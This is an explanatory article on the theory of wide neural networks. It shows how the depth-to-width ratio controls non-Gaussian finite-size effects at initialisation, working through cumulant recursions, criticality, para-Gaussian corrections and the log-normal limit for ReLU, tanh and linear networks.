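# The depth-to-width ratio of neural networks: how it controls finite-size effects, and comparing networks at a fixed ratio

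## Width, depth and random starting weights

The depth-to-width ratio of a neural network, $r = L/n$, is its number of layers, $L$, divided by the number of neurons in each hidden layer, $n$. The ratio matters most in the theory of fully connected networks, the simplest kind of deep network. There it controls how far a network with random starting weights departs from one with infinitely wide layers, whose behaviour mathematicians can calculate.

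Researchers often attribute differences in behavior between a small network and a large one to size, although the larger network usually has a different depth-to-width ratio too. For example, a network of 8 layers with 256 neurons each has $r = 1/32$. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights and lowers $r$ to 1/64. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of weights and raises $r$ to 1/16. Doubling both multiplies the number of weights by about eight and leaves $r$ unchanged. If a property of the network depends on $r$, only the third comparison isolates the effect of size, because the first two also change the network's shape.

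### The network and its starting weights

Each neuron in a network takes a weighted sum of the signals that reach it, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In a fully connected network every neuron receives signals from every neuron in the layer before. The weighted sum plus bias, before the activation function acts on it, is the neuron's preactivation. In the form that Yaida uses in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019), the preactivation of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ is

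$$z_i^{(\ell)} = b_i^{(\ell)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}^{(\ell)}\,\sigma\!\left(z_j^{(\ell-1)}\right).$$

The first layer takes the $n_0$ numbers of the input $x$ in place of the activations, and the preactivations of layer $L$ are the network's output.

Training starts from randomly drawn weights and biases, called the initialisation. The biases come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and variance $C_b$. The weights have mean zero and variance $C_W/n$, or $C_W/n_0$ in the first layer. Dividing by $n$ keeps signals at a reasonable size. Each neuron's weighted sum has $n$ terms, so its variance would grow in proportion to the width if the variance of each weight were fixed. Engineers settled on this rule long before the theory described here. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, trace it to a 1998 recipe of LeCun's.

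### Why wide networks are nearly Gaussian

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random terms of similar size is close to Gaussian. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, apply the theorem one layer at a time to get the behaviour of a wide network.

The argument is especially clear with Gaussian weights, as Nica and Ortmann show in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026). If the neurons of one layer are held fixed, each preactivation in the next layer is a sum of Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. Its variance is $C_b$ plus $C_W$ times the average of $\sigma(z_j)^2$ over the $n$ neurons below. That average varies between random draws by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. In an infinitely wide layer the average no longer varies, so the variance is a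 fixed number and the preactivations are Gaussian even when the layer below is not held fixed.

Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, gives the precise statement, which does not require Gaussian weights. Fix the depth and the numbers of inputs and outputs, and let the widths of all hidden layers go to infinity. The network then converges to a Gaussian process, meaning a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The separate outputs become independent of one another. A single function describes the whole limit: the kernel $K^{(\ell)}(x,x')$, the covariance of a neuron's preactivations for two inputs $x$ and $x'$. It starts from $K^{(1)}(x,x') = C_b + C_W\, x\cdot x'/n_0$, and each layer follows from the one before:

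$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = C_b + C_W\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\right],$$

where $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian with mean zero and the covariances that $K^{(\ell)}$ assigns to the two inputs.

In a ReLU network with one input and no bias, ReLU sets the half of the bell curve below zero to zero, so $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)^2] = K^{(\ell)}/2$ and $K^{(\ell+1)} = (C_W/2)\,K^{(\ell)}$. The variance stays the same through every layer when $C_W = 2$, but when $C_W = 1$ it halves at each layer and falls to about a millionth of its starting value after twenty layers.

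### What training does at infinite width

Gradient descent, the standard method of training, repeatedly changes all the weights and biases (together, the parameters $\theta$) a little in the direction that lowers the error on the training examples. What this does to the output $f$ depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

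One small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output at $x$ by $-\eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,g_i$, where $g_i$ is the derivative of the error with respect to the output on training example $x_i$. So $\Theta(x,x_i)$ measures how much a correction on example $x_i$ moves the output at $x$.

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that at fixed depth and infinite width this kernel is not random and does not change during training. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The kernel stays fixed because a wide network can fit the data with very small changes to each neuron. The output is a sum over $n$ neurons, each with an outgoing weight of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. If every neuron shifts by $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a coordinated direction, the output moves by $n \times 1/\sqrt{n} \times 1/\sqrt{n} = 1$. The change needed in each neuron therefore shrinks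 as the width grows and reaches zero in the limit.

Theorists disagree about how to define feature learning, but all accept Simon and colleagues' minimum requirement that the hidden activations on a given example move away from their initial values. In the standard analysis, these activations do not move at infinite width, which is a serious defect in the limit as a model of real networks. The limit also does not match experiment well. Hanin and Nica (2019) point out in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* that networks of large but finite width often do better than the infinite-width prediction when training starts with a large learning rate.

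The conclusion holds for a particular parametrisation, which is the rule for how initial weight sizes, multipliers and learning rates depend on width and depth. The standard analysis scales the last layer by $1/\sqrt{n}$. The mean-field parametrisation instead scales it by $1/n$ and raises the learning rate to match, which lets even infinitely wide networks learn features.

### Measuring the departure from a Gaussian

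To correct the infinite-width description, theorists first need a measure of how far a finite network is from it. Cumulants provide one. The first cumulant of a random quantity is its mean and the second is its variance. For a Gaussian every cumulant after the second is zero. The networks above are symmetric under a change of sign, which removes the third cumulant too, so the first informative one is the fourth. For a single variable $z$ with mean zero it is

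$$\kappa_4 = \mathbb{E}[z^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]^2.$$

For four different variables, the subtracted part is the sum of the three ways to split them into pairs and multiply the covariances.

Suppose that $z$ comes from a Gaussian whose variance is itself random, taking the values 0.5 and 1.5 with equal probability. The average variance is 1. A Gaussian of variance $s$ has $\mathbb{E}[z^4] = 3s^2$, so here $\mathbb{E}[z^4] = 3 \times (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 3.75$, and $\kappa_4 = 3.75 - 3 = 0.75$. The positive sign means that extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian with the same variance.

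In a finite-width network, each preactivation is Gaussian given the layer below, but its variance differs from one draw of the weights to the next. Over all draws, its fourth cumulant is three times the variance of this random variance. All the neurons in a layer share the same random variance, so their preactivations are not independent. When one is unusually large in magnitude, the others tend to be large too.

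For a ReLU network of width $n$ with one input, $C_b = 0$, $C_W = 2$ and a kernel of 1, Nica and Ortmann give the fourth cumulant of a neuron with $\ell$ hidden layers beneath it as $3\left[(1+5/n)^{\ell} - 1\right]$. They used this to correct the Gaussian approximation, then compared the corrected and plain Gaussian distributions with about 17 million simulated draws per layer at width 100. The corrected distribution fitted better after two, four and eight hidden layers, and the plain Gaussian's fit worsened with depth.

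### The expansion parameter is L/n

A perturbative expansion is a way to handle a problem that lies close to one with a known solution. It writes the answer as the known solution, plus a correction proportional to some small number, plus a further correction proportional to its square, and so on. If the number is small enough, the first correction or two will do. Since a wide network is close to an infinitely wide one, $1/n$ looks like the natural small number. Expanding the ReLU formula in $1/n$ gives

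$$\kappa_4 = 15\,\frac{\ell}{n} + \frac{75}{2}\,\frac{\ell(\ell-1)}{n^2} + \dots$$

The first term carries a factor of $\ell$ and the second, for a deep network, a factor of nearly $\ell^2$. Each extra power of $1/n$ brings an extra power of depth with it, so the terms shrink only if $\ell/n$ is small, however large $n$ may be. The formula gives these values:

| Width $n$ | Hidden layers $\ell$ | $\ell/n$ | Fourth cumulant | First term alone |
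|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.08 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.08 | 1.47 | 1.20 |

A network ten times as wide and ten times as deep is almost exactly as far from Gaussian as the original. Making the original ten times as wide at the same depth cuts the departure by more than a factor of ten.

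The theory's central claim is that finite-size effects in fully connected networks grow with the depth-to-width ratio $r = L/n$, rather than depending on width alone. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) sort networks by this ratio. As $r$ goes to zero, the infinite-width description is fairly accurate, but the network is not really deep. When $r is small but not zero, the description is accurate once the first correction is included. When $r$ is much greater than 1, networks vary so much from one random draw of starting weights to the next that neither description works.

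Other work on fully connected networks reaches similar conclusions. According to *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026), the corrections stop being negligible at a depth proportional to width. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026) cites an analysis in which terms nominally of a given order in $1/n$ are also multiplied by powers of the depth. Less has been proved rigorously. Celli bounds the distance between the network and a Gaussian by a multiple of $L/n$ for ReLU networks with one input and for linear networks, under suitable weight and bias variances. For general activation functions and weight distributions, the same paper guarantees convergence to a Gaussian only if depth grows no faster than the cube root of $\log_2 n$, which is about 2.2 at a width of a thousand and 2.7 at a million. Celli considers this condition stricter than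 necessary in several cases because the theorem is so general.

### History and the idea of an effective theory

The Gaussian limit comes from Bayesian statistics. Radford Neal wanted to know what a random choice of weights implies about the function that a network computes. In 1994 he showed that for a network with one hidden layer, suitable random weights give a Gaussian process as the number of hidden neurons goes to infinity. Williams noted in *Computing with infinite networks* that Neal had not given the covariance of this process, and calculated it for certain activation functions and weight distributions. Two groups published the extension to many layers in 2018, the same year that Jacot and his co-authors introduced the NTK.

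In 2019 Yaida derived the first correction in $1/n$ for finite-width networks, layer by layer and for arbitrary activation functions. To test it he fed one image of a handwritten digit to three-layer networks with hidden widths $n$ and $2n$, and recorded the output over a million random draws at each width. The corrected formula captured the departure from a Gaussian down to $n$ of about 10 for linear networks and about 30 for ReLU networks. Yaida noted that the corrections typically stay small when depth divided by width is much less than 1. In the same year Hanin and Nica studied the NTK of ReLU networks, allowing depth to vary. They proved that the kernel stays random, even as width goes to infinity, if depth grows in proportion to width, and suggested that expansions in $1/n$ could become expansions in $L/n$. The book by Roberts and Yaida, which grew out of research with Boris Hanin,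 used $r$ as the central quantity in a general treatment of networks before and during training.

The book uses an effective theory approach, a term in its subtitle that comes from physics. An effective theory describes a complicated system using only the few quantities that matter at the scale of interest. For example, engineers can predict how steam will behave from its pressure and temperature without tracking individual molecules. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, argues that such theories are useful because they are sparse, meaning that they predict the results of far more experiments than they have parameters.

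In a network of width 1,000, a million weights connect each pair of adjacent hidden layers. But to first order in $1/n$, where $n$ is the width, the distribution of a layer's preactivations on one input depends on only three numbers: the kernel, a small correction to it, and the fourth cumulant. The higher cumulants are of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, so they can be ignored at a fixed depth. If depth grows with width, ignoring them is safe only while the depth-to-width ratio $r$ is small.

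## How small departures from a Gaussian add up with depth

In a randomly initialised fully connected network, every hidden layer adds a small random fluctuation to the variance of the layer above it. If the starting weights have the right size, later layers neither amplify nor remove these fluctuations, so they accumulate roughly in proportion to depth. A calculation with a single input is enough to show this and to find the coefficient of the depth-to-width ratio $L/n$ for each activation function.

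### Each layer has a random variance

Let $S^{(\ell+1)}$ be the random variance that the preactivations of layer $\ell+1$ share once the neurons of layer $\ell$ are fixed:

$$S^{(\ell+1)} = C_b + \frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma\!\left(z_j^{(\ell)}\right)^2.$$

The variance of the first layer depends only on the input, which is not random, so the first layer is exactly Gaussian at any width. From the second layer on, the variance fluctuates by order $1/\sqrt{n}$. For example, in a ReLU network with $C_W = 2$, $C_b = 0$ and a kernel of 1, each neuron contributes $2\sigma(z)^2$, which has mean 1 and variance 5, to the average. After one hidden layer, the standard deviation of $S$ is $\sqrt{5/n}$, which is 22% of its mean at width 100 and 2.2% at width 10,000.

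The variance of $S$ is therefore of order $1/n$. Roberts and Yaida write it as $V/n$, where $V$ stays finite as the width grows, and call $V$ the four-point vertex. The fourth cumulant is three times the variance, so $\kappa_4 = 3V/n$. The factor of 3 counts the ways to split four variables into two pairs. Physicists keep track of such pairings with diagrams, in which a vertex is a point where lines meet.

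Because the neurons in a layer share $S$, the squares of their preactivations are correlated, although the preactivations themselves are not:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(z_1^2, z_2^2\right) = \mathrm{Var}(S) = \frac{V}{n}.$$

In the ReLU network at width 100, the correlation between the squares is about 0.02 after one hidden layer and 0.14 after eight. Nica and Ortmann work out what this does to the joint distribution of two neurons. If both have variance 1, their joint density is approximately the density for independent neurons multiplied by

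$$1 + \frac{V}{4n}\left(x^2-1\right)\left(y^2-1\right).$$

For a ReLU network of width 64 with four hidden layers, $V/n$ is 0.35. According to the formula, the two neurons are then about 1.8 times as likely as independent neurons to both lie two standard deviations from zero, and about 26% less likely to have one there and the other at zero.

### The recursion for the four-point vertex

The next step is to find how $V$ changes from one layer to the next. The variance of $S^{(\ell+1)}$ is a sum over pairs of neurons in layer $\ell$:

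$$\frac{V^{(\ell+1)}}{n} = \frac{C_W^2}{n^2}\sum_{j,k=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}\left(\sigma(z_j)^2,\ \sigma(z_k)^2\right).$$

In $n$ of these terms $j$ and $k$ are the same neuron. Each such term is the variance of $\sigma(z)^2$. Let $\langle\cdot\rangle$ denote an average over a Gaussian $z$ with mean zero and variance $K^{(\ell)}$. To leading order the $n$ terms add up to

$$\frac{C_W^2}{n}\left(\langle\sigma^4\rangle - \langle\sigma^2\rangle^2\right).$$

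This is new randomness, which arises because layer $\ell$ has a finite number of neurons to average over.

The other $n(n-1)$ terms involve two different neurons. These are independent once $S^{(\ell)}$ is known, so any covariance between their squared activations comes from the randomness of $S^{(\ell)}$. Let $g$ be the function that turns the kernel of one layer into the kernel of the next, $K^{(\ell+1)} = g(K^{(\ell)})$. If $S^{(\ell)}$ happens to lie slightly above $K^{(\ell)}$, the average variance in the next layer rises by $\chi$ times the difference, where $\chi$ is the slope of $g$:

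$$\chi = \frac{dK^{(\ell+1)}}{dK^{(\ell)}} = \frac{C_W}{2}\left\langle \frac{d^2}{dz^2}\,\sigma(z)^2\right\rangle.$$

Fluctuations shrink or grow by a factor of $\chi$ on their way through the layer, so their variance changes by a factor of $\chi^2$. Adding the two contributions and multiplying by $n$ gives

$$V^{(\ell+1)} = C_W^2\left(\langle\sigma^4\rangle - \langle\sigma^2\rangle^2\right) + \chi^2\, V^{(\ell)},$$

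with $V^{(1)} = 0$ and an error of order $1/n$. Yaida obtained this recursion in 2019 with the methods of theoretical physics, and Hanin (2024), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, proved it rigorously.

### Criticality

The recursion's behaviour depends mainly on $\chi$. If $\chi$ stays below 1, each layer damps the fluctuations it receives, so only the most recent layers matter. If it stays above 1, the fluctuations grow exponentially. At $\chi = 1$ they pass through unchanged, and $V$ is the sum of what each layer has added.

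Criticality is the choice of $C_b$ and $C_W$ that gives this last behaviour. Hanin defines it by three conditions: $g$ leaves some value $K^*$ of the kernel unchanged, $\chi$ equals 1 at $K^*$, and $\chi_\perp = C_W\langle\sigma'(z)^2\rangle$ also equals 1. The quantity $\chi_\perp$ measures how a small change in the covariance of two nearby inputs carries over to the next layer.

Roberts and Yaida take the word "critical" from the physics of magnets. Iron has a critical temperature that separates its magnetised and unmagnetised states. In a linear network, where $\sigma(z) = z$, signals explode with depth if $C_W > 1$ and vanish if $C_W < 1$, so the critical value is 1. It is 2 for ReLU and 1 for tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that levels off at $-1$ and $1$. The bias variance $C_b$ is zero in all three cases. Some activation functions, including the sigmoid and the softplus, have no critical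 setting.

In a 2022 version of the same paper, Hanin cites earlier work showing that deep fully connected networks train successfully only near criticality, unless they have aids such as connections that skip layers.

### Why ReLU gives 5, linear gives 2 and tanh gives 2/3

The useful measure of the departure from a Gaussian is $V/(nK^2)$, which does not depend on the overall size of the signal. At criticality it is approximately $\nu r$ at the last layer, where $\nu$ depends on the activation function. This approximation counts all $L$ layers, although only $L-1$ hidden layers come before the output, but the difference is small in a deep network.

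For ReLU, half of the Gaussian contributes nothing to the averages, so $\langle\sigma^2\rangle = K/2$ and $\langle\sigma^4\rangle = 3K^2/2$. With $C_W = 2$, each layer adds

$$4\left(\frac{3K^2}{2} - \frac{K^2}{4}\right) = 5K^2.$$

Since $g(K) = K$, the kernel stays constant and $\chi = 1$ at every layer. After $\ell$ hidden layers, $V = 5\ell K^2$, so $\nu = 5$.

For a linear network with $C_W = 1$, the averages are $\langle\sigma^2\rangle = K$ and $\langle\sigma^4\rangle = 3K^2$. Each layer adds $3K^2 - K^2 = 2K^2$, which gives $\nu = 2$.

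ReLU has the larger coefficient because it sets about half of the neurons to zero. The variance of the next layer is then an average over fewer active neurons and fluctuates more. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a slope $a$ rather than setting them to zero, lies in between. Hanin's formula for this family gives

$$\nu = \frac{6(1+a^4)}{(1+a^2)^2} - 1,$$

which is 4.9 for a slope of 0.1 and 3.1 for a slope of 0.5.

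Tanh takes more work because its kernel is not constant. Close to zero, $\tanh z \approx z - z^3/3$. Substituting this into the formula for the next kernel, with $C_W = 1$, gives

$$K^{(\ell+1)} \approx K^{(\ell)} - 2\left(K^{(\ell)}\right)^2.$$

The kernel shrinks towards zero, but slowly. After many layers it is close to $1/(2\ell)$ whatever its starting value. The slope is $\chi \approx 1 - 4K \approx 1 - 2/\ell$, a little below 1. Since the preactivations are small, tanh is almost linear, and each layer adds about $2K^2$ as in a linear network. Dividing the recursion by the square of the new kernel gives

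$$\frac{V^{(\ell+1)}}{\left(K^{(\ell+1)}\right)^2} \approx 2 + \left(1 - \frac{2}{\ell}\right)\frac{V^{(\ell)}}{\left(K^{(\ell)}\right)^2}.$$

The solution is $2\ell/3$, so $\nu = 2/3$. Each layer still adds 2, but later layers remove part of what earlier ones added. By layer $\ell$, only a fraction $(k/\ell)^2$ of the contribution from layer $k$ remains, and the sum of $2(k/\ell)^2$ over all layers is about $2\ell/3$. The damping occurs because tanh flattens out, so it reduces an unusually large signal by a larger proportion than usual, which brings the signal back towards its typical size.

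Hanin shows that the value 2/3 holds for a class of smooth functions that resemble tanh. The kernel shrinks at different rates for different functions in the class, but the rate cancels out of the ratio.

At first order, the random variance also slightly lowers the average of $S$ in a tanh network, because $g$ curves downwards. The recursion for the average gives a shift of about $r/3$ of the kernel. Roberts and Yaida note that small adjustments to the initial variances make such shifts unimportant relative to the fourth cumulant. A ReLU network with one input has no shift, because its $g$ is a straight line.

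### What happens away from criticality

Away from criticality, the result depends on the activation function. In a linear network with $C_W \neq 1$, the weight variance contributes a factor of $C_W^2$ per layer to both $V$ and $K^2$, which cancels in $V/K^2$. Roberts and Yaida's solution for linear networks shows that this ratio grows at the same rate for every $C_W$. The same holds for ReLU networks without biases, since multiplying all the weights by a constant only rescales the output. In these networks, criticality keeps the output at a usable size, but the departure from a Gaussian grows with $L/n$ even without it.

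Biases change the coefficient. If a ReLU network has $C_W = 2$ and a positive $C_b$, the kernel grows by $C_b at every layer, so early layers, where the kernel was small, contribute little. Solving the recursion gives $\nu = 5/3$ instead of 5.

For tanh, the initial weights determine whether the departure from a Gaussian keeps growing with depth. With $C_W$ above 1 and no biases, the kernel settles at a positive value where $\chi$ is less than 1. The recursion for $V$ then becomes a geometric series, and $V$ levels off at $1/(1-\chi^2)$ times the contribution of one layer, which is about 5.3 times if $\chi = 0.9$. The departure on a single input therefore stays of order $1/n$ however deep the network is. These weights have a serious drawback, though, because $\chi_\perp$ is greater than 1 and the outputs for two nearby inputs become unrelated as depth increases. With $C_W$ below 1, the signal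 shrinks exponentially until tanh is effectively linear, and $V/K^2$ grows by 2 per layer.

The rule that the departure grows with $L/n$ is therefore most useful for networks at or near criticality, which are also the deep fully connected networks that people can train.

### Hanin's hierarchy of cumulants

The fourth cumulant describes only the first correction, and whether that is enough depends on the size of the higher cumulants. Hanin proved that at fixed depth all odd cumulants are zero and the cumulant of even order $k$ is of order $n^{1-k/2}$, so the fourth is of order $1/n$, the sixth $1/n^2$ and the eighth $1/n^3$. The result covers any finite set of inputs, the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, and a very broad range of activation functions.

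These powers are the same as for an average of $n$ independent quantities, whose variance is of order $1/n$ and whose third cumulant is of order $1/n^2$. A cumulant of the preactivations of order $2k$ comes from the cumulant of order $k$ of the random variance $S$. Nica and Ortmann give the exact relation, which is a sum over all the ways to divide the variables into pairs, 3 for the fourth cumulant and 15 for the sixth. The neurons that $S$ averages over are not independent, and the hardest part of Hanin's proof was to show that they are close enough to independent for the powers of $1/n$ to be the same.

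Hanin also proved that the cumulants form a hierarchy. To leading order in $1/n$, a layer's cumulants up to a given order depend only on the previous layer's cumulants up to the same order. We can therefore solve the equations in sequence, calculating the kernel first, using it to find the fourth cumulant, and then using both to find the sixth.

Hanin solved the equations at criticality for ReLU, tanh and similar activation functions. The fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants, each divided by the matching power of the kernel, are proportional to $L/n$, $(L/n)^2$ and $(L/n)^3$ respectively. Hanin conjectures that this pattern continues at all orders and for every activation function at criticality.

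The theorem assumes that the width is large at a fixed depth, and its error terms may grow with depth in a way that it does not specify. So it establishes how the leading terms grow, but does not prove that they are accurate when width and depth are large together. Exact formulas cover this case for ReLU and linear networks, but there is no such formula for tanh.

Roberts and Yaida compare the layer-by-layer calculation with the renormalisation group, a method in physics for finding how the description of a system changes as finer details are averaged over. In a network, the details are the preactivations of earlier layers, and depth corresponds to the scale at which the system is examined. Averaging over one layer gives the next a distribution of the same general form, with slightly different constants. One of these constants, $V/n$ in suitable units, corresponds to the strength of the interaction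 between neurons and grows with depth. The recursion does not depend on this analogy.

### A Gaussian with one correction

The fourth cumulant also makes it possible to write down a better approximation to the distribution of a neuron. Nica and Ortmann call it para-Gaussian, from the Greek prefix for "beside". For a single preactivation with variance 1, the density is

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[1 + \frac{\kappa_4}{24}\left(x^4 - 6x^2 + 3\right)\right].$$

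The polynomial is positive near zero, negative when $|x|$ is between about 0.7 and 2.3, and positive again farther out, so the correction moves probability into the centre and the tails. For the ReLU network of width 100 with eight hidden layers, $\kappa_4$ is 1.43. Compared with the Gaussian, the corrected density is then 18% higher at zero, 36% lower at $x = 1.73$, and 2.8 times as high at three standard deviations.

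Nica and Ortmann measured accuracy with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At fixed depth, the distance between the network and a Gaussian is of order $1/n$. With the correction, it falls to order $1/n^2$. Making the layers ten times as wide therefore reduces the Gaussian's error by a factor of about ten and the corrected version's by about a hundred. The theorem covers any fixed number of neurons and inputs, provided the inputs are sufficiently distinct.

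The proof relies on the random variance. The preactivations are exactly Gaussian for a given value of $S$, so the probability of any event is an average of Gaussian probabilities over the possible values of $S$. Nica and Ortmann expand this average in powers of the difference between $S$ and its mean:

- The zeroth power gives the plain Gaussian.
- The first power averages to zero.
- The second power gives the variance of $S$, which is the fourth-cumulant correction.
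- The third power is already of order $1/n^2$.

Keeping more terms reduces the error. Nica and Ortmann report that Celli has separately used this method to obtain errors of order $1/n^m$ for any whole number $m$.

They simulated not only the single ReLU neuron at width 100 but also the outputs of one neuron for two different inputs, in a linear network of width 32 with four hidden layers. Over about four million random draws, the corrected density agreed closely with the simulation for typical values. The agreement was worst in the tails, where the corrected density kept rising relative to the Gaussian but the true density did not.

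Nica and Ortmann extend the recursion to several inputs, where each combination of inputs has its own four-point vertex. For ReLU, they have to evaluate the recursion's averages numerically. They find that neurons can be dependent even when they respond to different inputs. In a ReLU network, this dependence appears at first order even for two orthogonal inputs, because ReLU layers make their representations more similar.

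### When the first correction is not enough

The theorem's error is of order $1/n^2$ at a fixed depth, but the constant in front of $1/n^2$ grows with depth. The exact formula for ReLU networks with one input, $3[(1+5/n)^\ell - 1]$, shows how quickly this growth becomes important.

In such a network, $S$ at one layer equals $S$ at the layer below multiplied by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/n$. The average of $S^2$ therefore rises by a factor of exactly $1 + 5/n$ at every layer, which gives the formula. The first-order theory replaces this compound growth with simple growth, $15\ell/n$. At width 100 the values are:

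| Hidden layers $\ell$ | Exact fourth cumulant | First order | First and second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 4.96 | 3.00 | 4.43 |
| 50 | 31.4 | 7.50 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 391 | 15.0 | 52.1 |

At 8 layers the first-order value is 16% too low, and the second-order term removes most of the error. At 100 layers, where depth equals width, the first-order value is about 4% of the true one, and the second-order term removes little of the error because many later terms are just as important. The formula grows like $e^{5\ell/n}$, and a few terms approximate an exponential well only while its exponent is small. A product of many independent random factors also tends to a log-normal distribution rather than a slightly corrected Gaussian.

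For small $r$, the first-order value falls short by a fraction of about $5r/2$ in ReLU networks and about $r$ in linear ones. Keeping the shortfall below 10% requires $r$ below about 0.1 in a linear network and below about 0.04 in a ReLU network, which must therefore be at least 25 times as wide as it is deep.

Nica and Ortmann's simulations show the same failure. For a ReLU network of width 64 with 32 hidden layers ($r$ about 0.5), the exact value of $V$ is about 650, while the first-order recursion gives 160.

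The higher cumulants are another source of error. Roberts and Yaida calculate the sixth-order counterpart of $V/(nK^2)$ for linear networks, which is the third cumulant of $S$ divided by $K^3$. When width and depth are both large, the two quantities are

$$\text{fourth order: } e^{2r} - 1 \approx 2r, \qquad \text{sixth order: } e^{6r} - 3e^{2r} + 2 \approx 12r^2.$$

At $r = 0.01$ the sixth-order quantity is 0.0012, about 6% of the fourth-order one, which is small enough to ignore. At $r = 0.1$ it is 0.16, compared with 0.22 for the fourth-order quantity. At $r = 0.5$ it is 13.9, compared with 1.7, so a description that stops at the fourth cumulant omits the larger quantity. For ReLU the leading sixth-order term is $75r^2$, so it becomes too large to ignore at smaller ratios. For tanh, Hanin's recursion gives $\frac{16}{15}r^2$, which suggests that the first correction is accurate over a wider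 range of ratios.

The corrected density is negative at $x = \sqrt{3}$ whenever $\kappa_4$ is greater than 4, because the polynomial in the para-Gaussian formula reaches its lowest value, $-6$, at that point. The formula then no longer describes a valid probability distribution. This happens from 18 hidden layers on in a ReLU network of width 100, and once $r$ reaches about 0.17 in wider networks.

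First-order theory can also miss an effect entirely. For a linear network with two inputs at right angles, the recursion gives zero covariance between the square of one neuron's preactivation on the first input and the square of a different neuron's preactivation on the second. Nica and Ortmann's exact solution gives a positive covariance of about $(\ell/n)^2$. At width 32 with eight hidden layers, this covariance is 0.06, about a tenth of its value when both neurons receive the same input, and it shows up clearly in their simulations.

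## What happens when depth is comparable to width

When a network is about as deep as it is wide, adding more corrections to the Gaussian description does not help much, because many of the corrections are large. Mathematicians instead let depth and width go to infinity together, keeping the ratio $r = L/n$ fixed. Signals in such a network remain random no matter how large it becomes. Mathematicians can calculate much of this limit for linear and ReLU networks.

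### Why the expansion fails

For the critical ReLU network with one input, the exact value of $V/n$ is $(1+5/n)^\ell - 1$. The $k$-th term of its expansion in $1/n$ is

$$\binom{\ell}{k}\left(\frac{5}{n}\right)^k \;\to\; \frac{(5r)^k}{k!}$$

as depth and width grow at a fixed ratio. The width has dropped out, so enlarging the network at the same ratio does not make any of the terms negligible. At $r = 0.02$ the first three terms are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0002, and the first is enough. At $r = 1$ the first six are 5, 12.5, 20.8, 26.0, 26.0 and 21.7, and the full sum is 147. Nica and Ortmann conclude that a finite number of cumulants cannot describe the network once $r$ is of order one. For a linear network 2 takes the place of 5, so the expansion is useful when $\nu r$ is small.

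### The deep linear network

The linear network is simple enough to solve at every ratio. Without biases, its output is the input multiplied by one random matrix after another. A matrix of independent Gaussian weights turns any vector into a Gaussian vector whose variance depends only on the length of the original. With $C_W = 1$, each layer therefore multiplies the random variance $S$ by an independent factor, the average of $n$ squared standard Gaussians. This factor has mean 1 and variance $2/n$, so its mean square is $1 + 2/n$. After $\ell$ layers,

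$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right)^{\ell} \to e^{2r}.$$

At $r = 1$ the limit is 7.39. A network with 100 layers of 100 neurons is already close, at 7.24. First-order theory gives $1 + 2r = 3$.

The error of the first-order approximation is much larger for higher moments. The same argument gives $\mathbb{E}[S^k] \to e^{k(k-1)r}$, so at $r = 1$ the fourth moment of $S$ is about 163,000, while the first-order approximation gives 13.

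First-order theory also misses the dependence between two inputs at right angles. If each has a kernel of 1, the covariance of their random variances in Nica and Ortmann's exact solution tends to

$$\frac{e^{2r} + 2e^{-r} - 3}{3}.$$

At $r = 1$ this is 1.71, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.27. The correlation approaches one third as $r$ increases. It is absent at first order because it arises in two steps. First, random weights cause the two signals to overlap slightly. Then, weights that happen to be unusually large in the shared direction make both signals larger.

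Celli reports that other researchers have fully characterised the fixed-ratio limit of linear networks with Gaussian weights and no biases, for any finite set of inputs. In this limit, the outputs follow a mixture of Gaussians. They are Gaussian for a given covariance matrix, but the matrix is random whenever $r$ is above zero.

### The log-normal limit for one input

ReLU networks with one input behave similarly. The size of the signal factors out of each layer, so $S$ is again a product of independent random factors with mean 1, now each with variance $5/n$.

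The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the central limit theorem applies to $\log S$. If a factor is $1 + \epsilon$, its logarithm is about $\epsilon - \epsilon^2/2$, which has mean $-5/(2n)$ and variance $5/n$. Adding these over $L$ layers gives

$$\log S \approx \mathcal{N}\left(-\frac{5r}{2},\; 5r\right),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(m, v)$ is a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. A variable whose logarithm is Gaussian is called log-normal. For a linear network the mean is $-r$ and the variance is $2r$. In both cases the variance of $\log S$ is $\nu r$, the same expression that gives the first-order departure from a Gaussian. It remains proportional to $r$ even when the fourth cumulant grows exponentially.

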